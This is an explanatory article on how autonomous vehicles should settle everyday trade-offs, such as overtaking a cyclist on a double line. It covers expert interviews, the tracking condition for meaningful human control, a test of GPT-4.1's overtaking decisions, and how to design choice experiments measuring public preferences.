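# Public Preferences and Expert Judgement on How Autonomous Vehicles Should Behave

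## The driving decisions at issue and the two ways of settling them

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software makes the driving decisions for all or part of a trip. Many of those decisions are small, such as how long to wait at a crossing, how much room to leave when passing, where to pull over, and whether to bend a traffic rule that human drivers routinely bend. Often more than one choice is reasonably safe, but each favours different people, and the company that writes the software has to pick one. It can ask specialists which considerations ought to count, or measure what the public prefers. Regulators have the same two options when they write rules for AVs. If specialists and the public disagree, someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

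### A car behind a cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 AV experts a video of one such decision. A passenger is riding in an AV to the office for an important meeting and, at the car's current speed, will arrive on time in 20 minutes. The car then comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed. A solid double yellow line, which no vehicle may cross from either side, runs down the middle of the road, and there is no safe passing zone in sight. The opposite lane is currently empty.

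The passenger loses one minute for every two spent behind the cyclist, so ten minutes of following makes the passenger five minutes late. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, simulated much the same scene and specified what each party wants. In their model, the policymaker wants the AV to keep to its own lane. The cyclist wants the car to leave a wide gap when it passes and not to follow closely for long, since earlier research found that narrow gaps and prolonged close following both raise a cyclist's stress. The driver (the person in the car, whether or not that person is steering) wants to stop losing time.

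The simulation leaves out drivers queuing behind the AV. These drivers are delayed as long as the passenger, although they did not choose the car or its software, and they may start to overtake the whole line.

No manoeuvre suits all of these people. If the AV hangs well back, the rule-maker and the cyclist are content, but everyone else is delayed. Squeezing past inside the lane saves time and stays within the line, but leaves the cyclist little room. Swinging wide across the line gives the cyclist room and gets the passenger to the meeting, but it breaks the rule and exposes anyone coming round the bend to a risk the line is there to prevent.

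This problem is different from a malfunction. In November 2026 California regulators banned the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, from the state's freeways after a string of incidents. In one, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Nobody wanted the car to do that, and the remedy is better engineering. But better engineering would not settle whose time or comfort the AV behind the cyclist should sacrifice.

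### Routine conflicts and crash dilemmas

Much of the early writing on AV ethics dealt with crashes. In one example, a person steps in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either kill that person or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Philosophers call this a trolley case, and the Moral Machine, an online project, put similar cases to the public on a large scale. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) defines a trolley case by three conditions: a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the agent can choose who bears the harm, and the outcome of each option is certain. The cyclist scene meets none of them. A crash is avoidable, the AV distributes travel time, space and small changes in risk, and nobody can be sure that the opposite lane will stay empty.

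Himmelreich thinks the common objection that trolley cases are rare is weak, because rare events will happen eventually across enough driving and the software will do something when they do. He worries instead that the first two conditions conflict. A car with enough control left to determine who is hit will often have enough to avoid the collision. At low speed there may be time to choose, but hitting the wall would probably only injure the passenger, so the two harms would no longer be equal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, there may be no time to choose. He presents this as a possible inconsistency that depends on engineering facts, and he still sees a use for trolley cases in teaching and moral theory.

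His case for everyday situations rests on their scale and the specific answers they require. A driving instructor can tell a pupil to leave the cyclist enough room, but a programmer has to supply a distance, or a procedure for calculating one, and specify what happens to that distance when the lane is narrow or the passenger is late.

A human driver behind a cyclist decides what to do in the moment and may do the opposite tomorrow. Suryana and colleagues point out that AVs have to encode such trade-offs systematically across all vehicles. Parking records from Austin, Texas, may show the same kind of choice repeated across a fleet. Digital Trends' *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* reports 83 citations since 2024, and 64 violations in the records concerned tow-away zones. The article attributes this concentration to a repeated weakness in how the fleet picks a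 place to stop. That is plausible, but parking officers may also patrol tow-away zones more than other kerbs, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases invite a moral answer where the situation calls for a political one. Someone considering the tunnel case asks what would be right, but a city deciding how thousands of cars should treat its cyclists needs an arrangement its residents can live with even though they will go on disagreeing about what is right. In an article for general readers, Himmelreich says that such questions concern everyone in a city or society, which therefore has to agree on answers.

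### A dispute over bike lanes

San Francisco has had such a dispute in 2026 over Waymo's cars, which often pull into bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. In Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026), Christopher White, executive director of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, says the practice is neither legal nor safe. By his account, Waymo told advocates that respecting bike lanes was "too high a bar" because customers expect to get out there. Waymo had not answered a Futurism reporter's request for comment when the site's *Waymo Has a Bike Lane Problem* appeared soon afterwards. One cyclist is suing the company, alleging that a passenger leaving a Waymo opened a door into her path and that she was thrown into a second Waymo, also in the bike lane.

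In June, a video of a Waymo stopped in a green bike lane near San Francisco's baseball stadium, with a cyclist and an electric scooter steering around it, drew more complaints. In a statement to the San Francisco Chronicle, relayed by the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal in *自駕計程車Waymo頻頻停靠自行車道 舊金山將開罰*, Waymo said that it was looking into stops at that location, that picking up and dropping off passengers is complex, and that it supports both more loading zones and better protection for bike lanes. California law generally bars motor vehicles from parking in bike lanes, with exceptions for work such as towing and refuse collection. The city's transport agency said that robotaxis and other ride-hailing cars should use loading zones. Some observers defended the car because, they said, everybody drops off passengers there.

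Much as in the case of the cyclist on the double line, this decision involves a passenger's convenience, a cyclist's safety, a rule, and a custom of ignoring the rule. But cyclists differ among themselves, and so do passengers. Kendra Ramsey directs the California Bicycle Coalition, which also speaks for cyclists. In the Los Angeles Times' *I feel safer around a Waymo* (2026), she welcomes Waymo's expansion as a gain in safety and praises the way its engineers have thought about bicyclists' behaviour. The same article features Jessie Wolinsky, who is legally blind and has taken 644 Waymo rides. Where the door opens presumably matters more to a blind passenger than to a sighted commuter.

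Even if White's account is right, "customers expect it" is a claim about what some people want. Nobody in the dispute has published measurements of how many people want it, how strongly they want it, or what they would give up for it. Nor has anyone shown that customers are the right people to ask.

### What experts know and what the public can tell

A *reason* is a consideration that justifies a driving action, such as safety, legality or comfort. Mere motives don't count. Fear of an angry boss may explain why the passenger wants the car to overtake, but it doesn't settle whether the meeting justifies crossing the line. A *reason catalogue* is a structured list of the reasons that an AV's behaviour should respond to, and one way to draw it up is to interview experts. Experts are useful because they know things a passenger can't tell from the back seat, such as how fast an oncoming car closes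 the gap, how a cyclist reacts to a car close behind, and why a road authority painted a double line on that stretch.

Knowing the consequences does not settle how much each should count. A traffic engineer may be able to estimate how much a closer pass raises the cyclist's risk, but that expertise can't determine how many minutes saved for a stranger would make up for it. Researchers turn to the public for that judgement, usually by collecting *stated preferences*, which they infer from people's answers about hypothetical options rather than from their behaviour. The options have to be hypothetical because a passenger can seldom choose between two AVs that differ only in how they treat a double line.

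In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly among described options so that researchers can infer how much each feature matters to them. A respondent might see one car that follows the cyclist for three minutes and stays in its lane, and another that crosses the line at once and passes 1.5 metres from the cyclist. The next pair has a different delay and passing distance. Researchers can use many answers from many people to estimate how much delay respondents would accept to keep the car on its own side of the road.

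The two kinds of evidence depend on each other. A choice experiment can only weigh the features its designers included, and an AV cannot use a catalogue without weights to resolve a conflict between two entries.

### Four questions that people run together

In arguments about AV behaviour, it is easy to confuse what an AV will do, what it should do, what people would accept, and what they would choose for themselves, though each question needs different evidence.

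Testing shows what an AV will do, which a survey cannot. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, spent three days and about 400 kilometres testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), the car tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law does not allow it. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that on one drive the car tried four times to overtake the same cyclist, and the supervising driver aborted each attempt. The test cannot show, however, whether the Belgian rule is a good one.

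What an AV should do is a question about justification, which evidence can inform but not settle alone. A person may think that the car ought to wait behind the cyclist, not mind when a neighbour's car passes, and still buy the model that passes. People can hold all three attitudes at once, and a survey will record whichever one its wording elicits. The gap between what people think an AV ought to do and what they would choose for themselves is well documented for crash dilemmas. Himmelreich cites research by Bonnefon and colleagues in which most people would not want to use an AV that made the decisions they thought ethically preferable. Crash studies cannot show whether the gap is as wide when the choice is between waiting five minutes and crossing a painted line.

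In San Francisco, White was talking about what the cars should do, while the reply he attributes to Waymo was about what riders choose for themselves, so both statements could be true.

### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a philosophical standard for what an AV should do, without fixing the answer in advance. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they wrote mainly about weapons, where the fear was that nobody would be answerable for a killing by a machine. They argue that humans keep meaningful control over a system only if it meets two conditions. The *tracing condition* requires that one can trace any outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. The *tracking condition* requires that the system respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts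 that bear on them.

A machine can behave correctly on one occasion without responding to the relevant reasons. To tell the difference, the paper adapts a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether a person would still have held a belief if it had been false. For a machine, the test is what it would have done if the reasons had been different. The paper's example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies perfectly well but was found to rely on snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

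An AV can fail in the same way if it stays behind the cyclist because its planner never lets it cross a solid line. In the original scene, that may look like respect for the law and patience with the cyclist. But if the car still stays behind when the cyclist stops, gets off and waves it round, with a clear view for half a kilometre, then its earlier good conduct did not depend on the balance of reasons, which now favours overtaking. To pass the same test, an AV that overtakes because the opposite lane is empty must hold back when a lorry comes into view.

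In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio adapted the condition to cars that switch between human and automated driving, using a standard model of the driving task from traffic psychology. Later work on driving sorts reasons by level into strategic ones, such as getting to the office on time, tactical ones, such as overtaking a cyclist, and operational ones, such as braking or steering now. It also includes moral reasons, such as avoiding harm.

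Asking users whether they are happy may not be a reliable way to check for tracking. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched interviews with 99 users of Tesla's system for passages about safety and trust, and judged in each whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. In every passage where drivers felt unsafe, it had not. But in seven of the 26 passages where drivers felt safe about the car's braking, the braking did not match their reasons either. Some of these drivers felt safe because they kept a foot ready to override the car, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

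The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons the system should track, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. It requires only that they be human reasons. On their account, a system can ignore its operator and remain under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers. It can also track bad reasons, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a good system. An AV that waits behind the cyclist tracks the legislator's reasons but may not track the passenger's, so two people who accept the condition can still disagree about whether the AV meets it.

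Everyone in that list of examples helps make or govern the machine, but the cyclist does not. In their simulation, Suryana and colleagues also consider the reasons of cyclists and other vulnerable road users, but not those of the drivers stuck behind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the choice of whose reasons are relevant as a normative one that the definition cannot settle. Researchers make a similar choice whenever they decide whom to interview or survey.

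## Collecting reasons from experts

For the study that supplied the cyclist scene, Suryana and colleagues interviewed people who research or build AVs. Milford and colleagues had already put trolley problems to such experts, but few researchers had asked them systematically about ordinary driving. In the final version, published in 2026, the team reports who took part, which expert gave which reason and how it sorted the answers, in enough detail for readers to check much of the catalogue against the interviews.

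### Who took part

The researchers began with their own professional networks and chose people by publication record, institution and subject. Early participants then recommended others (snowball sampling). The team contacted 35 experts and interviewed the 18 who agreed. Twelve work in academia and six in industry, and their fields include motion planning, ethics, traffic psychology, safety assurance and law. They reported an average of more than five years of direct involvement in AV development.

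The article says the 18 experts come from seven countries, but the participant list includes only four, with seven people from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from the United Kingdom and one from Israel. The team approached people in seven countries, but nobody from Italy, Belgium or Japan is on the list. The article warns that its findings reflect Western views, so the error changes little, but repeating the figure would make the panel sound broader than it was.

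The team invited participants as specialists, not as cyclists, passengers or drivers stuck in the queue, though some of the Dutch participants presumably cycle to work. One part of the questionnaire, printed in the 2025 preprint by Suryana and colleagues, asked the experts to imagine being the cyclist and rate, at seven moments during an overtake, how far the AV considered their wish to ride with a sense of safety. An expert on cyclist behaviour may guess well, but is still guessing about someone else. In the doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) holds that designing AVs to respond to human reasons requires a way to identify the relevant people. Consulting a panel of specialists does little to identify them.

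### From an hour of talk to a list

Each interview took place by video call and was meant to last 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewer read the questions aloud from a shared screen and did not react to the answers. The interviewer first asked three open questions about what AVs should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects they should consider, and how those aspects might affect the plan. The experts answered these before seeing the cyclist video, but the invitation could have influenced their answers because it had described the study as one about trade-offs in overtaking.

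The researchers then cut the transcripts into single statements and separated the behaviour each expert recommended from the reason for it. For example, slowing down near pedestrians is a behaviour, and protecting vulnerable road users is a reason for it. The distinction matters because one behaviour can have several reasons, and the reason determines when the behaviour should stop. Once a barrier separates pedestrians from the road, an AV can speed up again if it slowed down to protect them, but not if it slowed down because of a speed limit.

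Experts sometimes gave no reason, in which case the researchers inferred one from the rest of what the person had said. This is an established technique in interview research, but it means that some entries are the researchers' interpretations rather than the experts' own claims. The researchers' deposited dataset, *Processed data from expert interviews on reasons and principles* (2025), includes the lists of reasons, the preferred manoeuvres and the agreement scores, but not the recordings. Readers can therefore check the counts but cannot listen to the passages from which the researchers inferred a reason.

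The coders then gave each reason two labels. The first was its level, which could be strategic, tactical, operational or normative, with normative covering law and social expectations as well as morals. The second was the person whose reason it was, such as a lawmaker, a designer, an occupant or a vulnerable road user. Suryana and colleagues found that normative reasons mostly belonged to distant parties such as policymakers and the general public, while reasons at the other levels belonged more often to occupants and designers. They present this as empirical support for the theory from which they took the levels. However, the coders considered whose reason it was when they decided on its level, so some link between person and level was bound to appear, and the support is weaker than it looks.

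One author drew up the list of reasons, and members of the team then assigned levels independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The team reports 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, both respectable. For strategic reasons kappa was only 0.11 to 0.22, and for operational reasons 0.00 to 0.18. Kappa can come out low for a rare label even when coders mostly agree, which may explain part of this. The coders then talked through their differences until none remained, but a consensus reached in a meeting is poor evidence that another team would reach the same one.

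The kappa scores don't measure whether a second reader would have found the same reasons in the transcripts or grouped them in the same way. A single author compiled the list, and the team worked out the finer categories together. For someone programming an AV, agreement on these steps matters much more than whether saving time counts as strategic or tactical.

### The thirteen categories

The resulting catalogue has thirteen categories. For each one, the table gives an example, the people the study associates with that example, and the number of experts with at least one entry in the category, according to the study's summary.

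| Category | Example from the interviews | People concerned | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Follow traffic rules even when moral guidance is unclear, because they remain a stable reference | Lawmakers | 6 |
| Social appropriateness | Stop at a red light with no hazard in sight, out of respect for what society expects | Road users, public, local community | 5 |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic moving smoothly to save fuel and cut emissions | Public, designers | 1 |
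| Fairness | Give every user the same safety functions, whatever their income | Designers | 6 |
| Efficiency | Avoid needless hesitation that disrupts traffic | Road users | 3 |
| Acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers find comfortable enough to keep using | Occupants | 1 |
| Cultural adaptation | Yield as local people do: Dutch cyclists usually ride on until a pedestrian clearly steps out, which might look wrong in California | Road users | 2 |
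| Safety | Leave extra room when something blocks the view | Road users | 8 |
| Interaction management | Slow down visibly so that a pedestrian can tell it is safe to cross | Road users | 9 |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Occupants | 4 |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the surroundings on routine stretches | Designers | 1 |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing back control | Designers, occupants | 1 |
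| Vigilance and readiness | Do not count on a driver staying alert through long automated stretches | Designers, occupants | 1 |

Five of the thirteen categories rest on one expert each, and only three people stand behind those five. A traffic psychologist supplied two of them. If that one person had declined the invitation, the catalogue would have had eleven categories. (For acceptance, the article's summary credits one expert and its text another.)

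The researchers checked whether they had interviewed enough people by tracking when new categories appeared. All thirteen had come up by the fourteenth interview, and the last four interviews added none, which they take as a sign that the main themes had settled. That seems right for the broad themes, but five of the thirteen categories came up only once. Ecologists use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey has missed, and the same reasoning suggests that there are more categories to find. The researchers also say that their list is not exhaustive.

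Some categories are not relevant to the car behind the cyclist. Control transition and vigilance concern cars that a human must be ready to take over, and according to the paper, both matter less as automation increases. Continuous control is a requirement for driving at all, so it gives the AV no reason to prefer overtaking to waiting.

A designer who received only the thirteen category names would also miss disagreements within a category. Under safety, one industry consultant said the AV should give priority to protecting its occupants in uncertain situations, while a researcher wanted it to make room for vulnerable road users even when it was unsure that any were there. These two views could call for different manoeuvres on a narrow road with a cyclist ahead. Experts also disagreed about rule compliance. Four treated obeying traffic law as a moral baseline, while an AV safety consultant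 thought it could be safer to match the speed of surrounding traffic than to hold strictly to the legal limit.

### What the experts said about the cyclist

After the open questions, the experts watched the cyclist video. According to Suryana and colleagues' preprint, the researchers then asked what the experts believed all traffic participants "will do". They followed up with questions about the reasons for those actions, other influences, and cases where people's intentions might conflict. None of these questions was about what the AV ought to do, and the researchers say they deliberately avoided prompting such judgements. Some experts offered recommendations anyway, so the analysis separates these from predictions.

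Experts who predicted that the AV would stay behind mostly cited the law and safety, and some pointed out that engineers program AVs to obey a double line. Those who predicted an overtake gave a wider range of reasons, including efficiency, comfort and the patience of drivers behind. But five of the experts who spoke of overtaking expected the human to take control and do it. Their answers predict what impatient commuters would do, so they offer little guidance on what the software should do and none on robotaxis. A British expert expected the AV itself to overtake, because drivers in the United Kingdom may legally pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour.

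Only one expert said that the AV should stay behind, arguing that AVs are programmed to follow traffic rules and should continue to be. This expert was also the only person on the panel who specialised in AV law. We can't tell from one lawyer how lawyers in general would answer, but the balance of opinion might have been quite different if the panel had included six.

The experts who recommended overtaking thought waiting also had drawbacks. A car that holds up traffic may create risk further back, a cyclist may find it stressful to have a car close behind, and passengers may lose faith in a vehicle that seems too cautious. Nobody claimed that the passenger's meeting was enough to justify crossing the line.

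Experts cited safety as a reason for both choices. A specialist in motion planning saw it as a reason to stay behind and avoid a risky manoeuvre, while the consultant who would match traffic speed saw it as a reason to pass and keep traffic flowing. Adding "safety" to a catalogue of reasons therefore does not settle whether an AV should pass. Part of this dispute is factual and depends on how often a queue behind a slow AV leads someone to overtake recklessly, compared with how often a car appears in a lane that looked empty. Researchers could measure both, and asking more experts for their opinions would be a poor substitute.

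Suryana and colleagues infer from the experts' explanations that safety was non-negotiable but legality was conditional. Even experts who favoured overtaking wanted a clear opposite lane or enough distance from the cyclist, whereas many would let the car cross the double line if doing so made traffic safer or smoother. The experts must still have been willing to accept some risk when the car crossed, since, as one of them remarked, an AV that insisted on zero risk might not move at all. The interviews didn't establish how much risk they would accept.

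The researchers also described what the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker each wanted, and asked the experts whose intentions should count most. One expert refused to rank them, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. Twelve of the other 17 put the cyclist first, and the remaining five put the policymaker first. Ten put the passenger last.

Some of this was predictable because the descriptions gave the cyclist a concern for safety and the passenger a concern for punctuality. The ranking also fits poorly with the recommendations to overtake. The AV can keep a safe distance from the cyclist by staying behind or by passing wide, so the choice depends on whether the policymaker's or the passenger's wishes take priority. Ten of the 17 experts ranked the policymaker above the passenger, which favours staying behind. The experts who wanted the AV to overtake relied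 on considerations that the ranking left out, such as the queue and the stress of being followed. The authors say the ranking reinforces their findings from the open answers, which is true of the priority given to the cyclist but not of the choice of manoeuvre.

### Three principles, and how many experts support them

From this material the researchers derive three principles for the cyclist scene:

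1. The AV must always put the safety of the most vulnerable road users above the interests of better protected people, including its own passengers.
2. Obeying the law is the default. The AV may depart from it, within careful limits, when strict obedience would conflict with the safety of vulnerable users or with collective interests, such as sparing road users confusion, discomfort or indirect risk. Safety must be fully maintained.
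3. Any departure must serve the wider public good and not merely the convenience of the people in the car.

Under these principles, the commuter's meeting cannot justify crossing the double line, but relief for the cyclist or the drivers behind might. The 2025 preprint, which drew on the same interviews, was more permissive. Suryana and colleagues favoured pragmatic action wherever strict compliance got in the way of values such as comfort or efficiency, provided that safety did not suffer, and set no public-good condition. The published version adds the ranking exercise, which may be why it gives the passenger's interests less weight. The experts' interview answers were the same in both versions, so the principles depend a good deal on how the researchers combined them. The published article does not describe any step in which the experts reviewed the principles.

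The article reports that six experts wanted the AV to overtake and one wanted it to stay behind. It attributes no recommendation to the other 11. Overtaking was therefore favoured by six of the seven who volunteered a view, but by only a third of the panel. Some of the others may well have agreed. One ethicist, for instance, thought that human drivers would find it "stupid" for the AV to wait while the opposite lane was empty. But the experts were asked what would happen, so their answers cannot establish what those 11 think should happen.

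For a better question in the same interview, the experts saw three clips, in which the AV stayed behind, squeezed past within its lane, or passed using the opposite lane, and ranked them by preference. Neither version of the article reports the rankings. The deposited dataset includes preferred manoeuvres, so anyone who wants a firmer count can start there.

A later paper, *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), cites the interview study for the statement that "a clear majority of AV experts recommend overtaking". In the published interviews, the six experts who recommended overtaking are a clear majority only if one leaves out everybody who made no recommendation. This matters because the *CARE-Drive* experiment used overtaking as the correct answer.

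### An AI model with and without the catalogue

CARE-Drive is a method for testing whether an AI model's driving decisions respond to human reasons. The researchers applied it to vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. Each model received a simulated dashboard view of the cyclist, the speeds and distances, and the time the AV had been following (24 seconds), and had to choose whether to stay behind or overtake. In some runs, the prompt also contained all thirteen categories, written as a policy to avoid physical harm first and then weigh the other reasons against each other by stated principles. The researchers ran each version 30 times because the models' answers vary.

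The table shows how many of the 30 runs ended in a decision to overtake on an empty road.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, with an instruction to think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, with an instruction to compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The models never crossed the double line to overtake when the prompt left out the experts' reasons, even if it told them to think step by step. When the prompt combined that instruction with a list of reasons compiled from 18 interviews, the largest model overtook every time. Whoever writes such a list is therefore making a decision about how the car drives.

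The experiment doesn't show which part of the list made the difference. The team gave the model all thirteen categories together, along with instructions for weighing them, and didn't test a shorter or different list. The categories themselves may have caused the change, but any text inviting the model to weigh legality against other things might have had the same effect. The team also didn't test whether dropping the five categories that rest on a single expert would change the outcome.

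The perfect score also did not hold when Suryana and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the same empty road. The overtaking rate ranged from 50 to 97 percent, depending on the style of prompt and the permitted length of the answer. They then picked the prompt that compared both options, because it agreed best with the supposed expert view across several scenes. One of those scenes had an oncoming car, and the model's decision to overtake in 28 of 30 runs counted in the prompt's favour. But the experts had watched a video with an empty opposite lane, and some had made that a condition for overtaking. Nobody asked them about an oncoming car. They might have accepted overtaking in that scene, since the car was 8.5 seconds from a collision, well above the 3.3 seconds or so that the paper cites as typical of human drivers.

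For the last stage the team kept the oncoming car and varied five things: the time to collision, whether a car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the AV had been following, and whether the answer had to be short. That makes 120 combinations and 3,600 runs. The researchers summarised the results with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the probability $p$ of overtaking:

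$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.953 + 3.015\,T + 1.330\,B - 0.872\,U - 0.049\,F - 4.184\,L$$

Here $T$ is the time to collision and $F$ the following time, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $B$, $U$ and $L$ equal 1 if there is a car behind, an urgent passenger or a limit on answer length, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Each factor multiplies the odds of overtaking by $e$ raised to the power of its coefficient.

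| Single change from the starting case | Odds multiplied by | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7 | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Car waiting behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Following for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| Answer limited to a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

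The model responds to the oncoming car as the tracking condition requires. When the gap grows, the reason for holding back weakens, and the model overtakes more often. Its response to a car behind also matches the experts, several of whom worried about holding up traffic. On the empty road, however, the model with the same prompt overtook less often when there was a car behind, 40 percent of the time instead of 77.

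In the model, passenger urgency favoured staying behind over overtaking, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They compare the model with human drivers, who take more risks when pressed for time. The result is less surprising given the interviews, in which the experts gave the passenger's punctuality little weight. However, that would explain only a small push towards overtaking or none at all, and none of the three principles makes a passenger's hurry a reason to stay behind.

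How long the car followed the cyclist had no detectable effect, although three experts had named the cyclist's stress at having a car close behind as a reason to pass. The times tested ranged only from 12 to 24 seconds, so following for longer might have had an effect.

The effect of answer length is the most troubling result. According to the fitted equation, when the oncoming car is at its furthest, limiting the answer to a few sentences cuts the chance of overtaking from 74 percent to about 4 percent. That instruction has nothing to do with the road, the cyclist or the law, yet it had a larger effect than varying the safety margin across the whole range tested. This resembles an image classifier labelling an animal a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Allowing long answers isn't a practical remedy, because they took nearly 20 seconds on average in the oncoming-car scene, and the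 traffic would have changed by then.

These figures describe GPT-4.1, which was already an old model when the paper came out in February 2026. The authors say they left out GPT-5.2, which was available, because of access and cost. Current models are several generations newer and may respond quite differently. The dependence on the catalogue could persist in other software, including the supervision framework that Suryana and colleagues simulated, because any system built to follow a list of reasons needs somebody to write it.

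### Checking an expert catalogue

These questions are worth asking of any catalogue that a company or regulator proposes to use:

- Which professions, countries and groups of road users are missing from the participant list?
- Did the interviewer ask what the car will do, or what it should do?
- How many experts stand behind each category?
- Which reasons did the experts state themselves, and which did the analysts infer? Did a second person go through the transcripts independently?
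- Is it clear whose safety or comfort each entry refers to?
- When two entries conflict, is there any measure of how much one should outweigh the other?
- If a later paper or policy cites "the experts", does its count match the original interviews?

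## Designing a choice experiment about driving behaviour

Researchers can use a discrete choice experiment to estimate how many seconds of delay people would accept to give a cyclist another half metre of room, but the estimate depends heavily on the experiment's design.

Most guidance on these decisions comes from environmental and health economics, where researchers often have to value things that nobody buys. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) is the broadest. For health research, *Constructing Experimental Designs for Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johnson, Lancsar and Marshall, 2013) covers the statistical design, *Stated-Preference Survey Design and Testing in Health Applications* (2025) covers writing and testing the survey, and *An Overview of Data Collection in Health Preference Research* (Ozdemir, Quaife and colleagues, 2025)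 covers recruiting people to take it.

An *attribute* is a feature that varies between options, such as passing distance, and a *level* is a value it takes, such as 1.5 metres. A *profile* is one complete option, with a level for every attribute.

### Choosing the attributes

The expert interviews in the preprint *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) are a good place to start when choosing attributes. Three of the reasons that experts gave translate directly into attributes: lateness becomes delay, legality becomes line crossing, and an empty opposite lane becomes the gap to oncoming traffic. Passing distance is a fourth attribute.

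Experts may still miss something that people on the road notice. In *Drivers' and cyclists' safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers*, Rasch, Moll and colleagues (2022) had 18 drivers overtake a robot cyclist on a Swedish airfield and rate their discomfort. They also analysed ratings from eight young men who cycled on rural roads near Valencia and pressed a button after each car passed to show how risky it had felt. Drivers felt less safe when an oncoming vehicle was close, while cyclists felt less safe when the overtaking car was close or fast. The samples are small and the two experiments differed in many ways, but the contrast fits the dangers each group faces. Researchers who consulted only drivers might have overlooked passing speed.

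Passing speed is also missing from the four attributes above, and leaving it out can distort their weights. If respondents assume that a car delayed by only ten seconds must pass fast, their dislike of speed will make a short delay look less attractive than it is. Stating the same passing speed for every option prevents this, but the experiment still can't measure how much speed matters.

Lay focus groups reduce the risk of such omissions. Johnston and colleagues suggest four to six groups as a rough minimum, and more when the subject is unfamiliar, as AVs are to most people. One-to-one interviews avoid group pressure and allow more detailed questions, but participants can't prompt ideas in each other. For the cyclist case, researchers should talk to regular cyclists, passengers, drivers who get stuck in the queue and people who don't drive.

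Lay people also need some say in which attributes an experiment includes. *Preferences for Mobile App Features to Support People* (Hewage, Senanayake and colleagues, 2025), a study about people with chronic heart disease, drew 38 possible attributes from earlier papers and added two after interviews with seven patients and eight health professionals. Two members of the research team cut the list to seven, and a panel of doctors and researchers chose the final four. Interviewees had raised data security and subscription charges, but neither made the final list, so the experiment could not measure how much they matter.

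The protocol *Patient preferences in genetic newborn screening for rare diseases* gives focus groups more influence. Their ranking determines which attributes go forward, and experts then advise on what is practical. This order seems better for driving too. Experts can remove a feature that no AV could sense or control, but not merely because they think it unimportant. Respondents can also help late in the process. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, by Gros, Kester and colleagues in Utrecht (2025), added environmental harm because participants in earlier work had suggested it.

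The list of attributes has to stay short, because people start ignoring some of them when there are too many. *Preoperative information needs and preferences of refractive surgery patients* cites a maximum of seven attributes, with two to four levels each. The cyclist experiment could therefore add passing speed as a fifth attribute, but this would triple the number of profiles.

### Setting the levels

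| Attribute | Levels | How to describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10, 30 or 60 seconds | Time the passenger loses before the car gets past |
| Passing distance | 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 metres | Space between the car and the cyclist |
| Line crossing | None, partial or full | All wheels in lane; some wheels over the line; whole car over the line |
| Gap to oncoming traffic | 6 seconds, 9 seconds or no car in sight | Time before the AV and the oncoming car would meet |

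Johnston and colleagues advise against vague levels such as "high" and "low". Respondents may picture different distances when they read "small gap", and the researcher would not know which distance each had in mind. The gap levels in the table are the three conditions that Rasch and colleagues used on the airfield.

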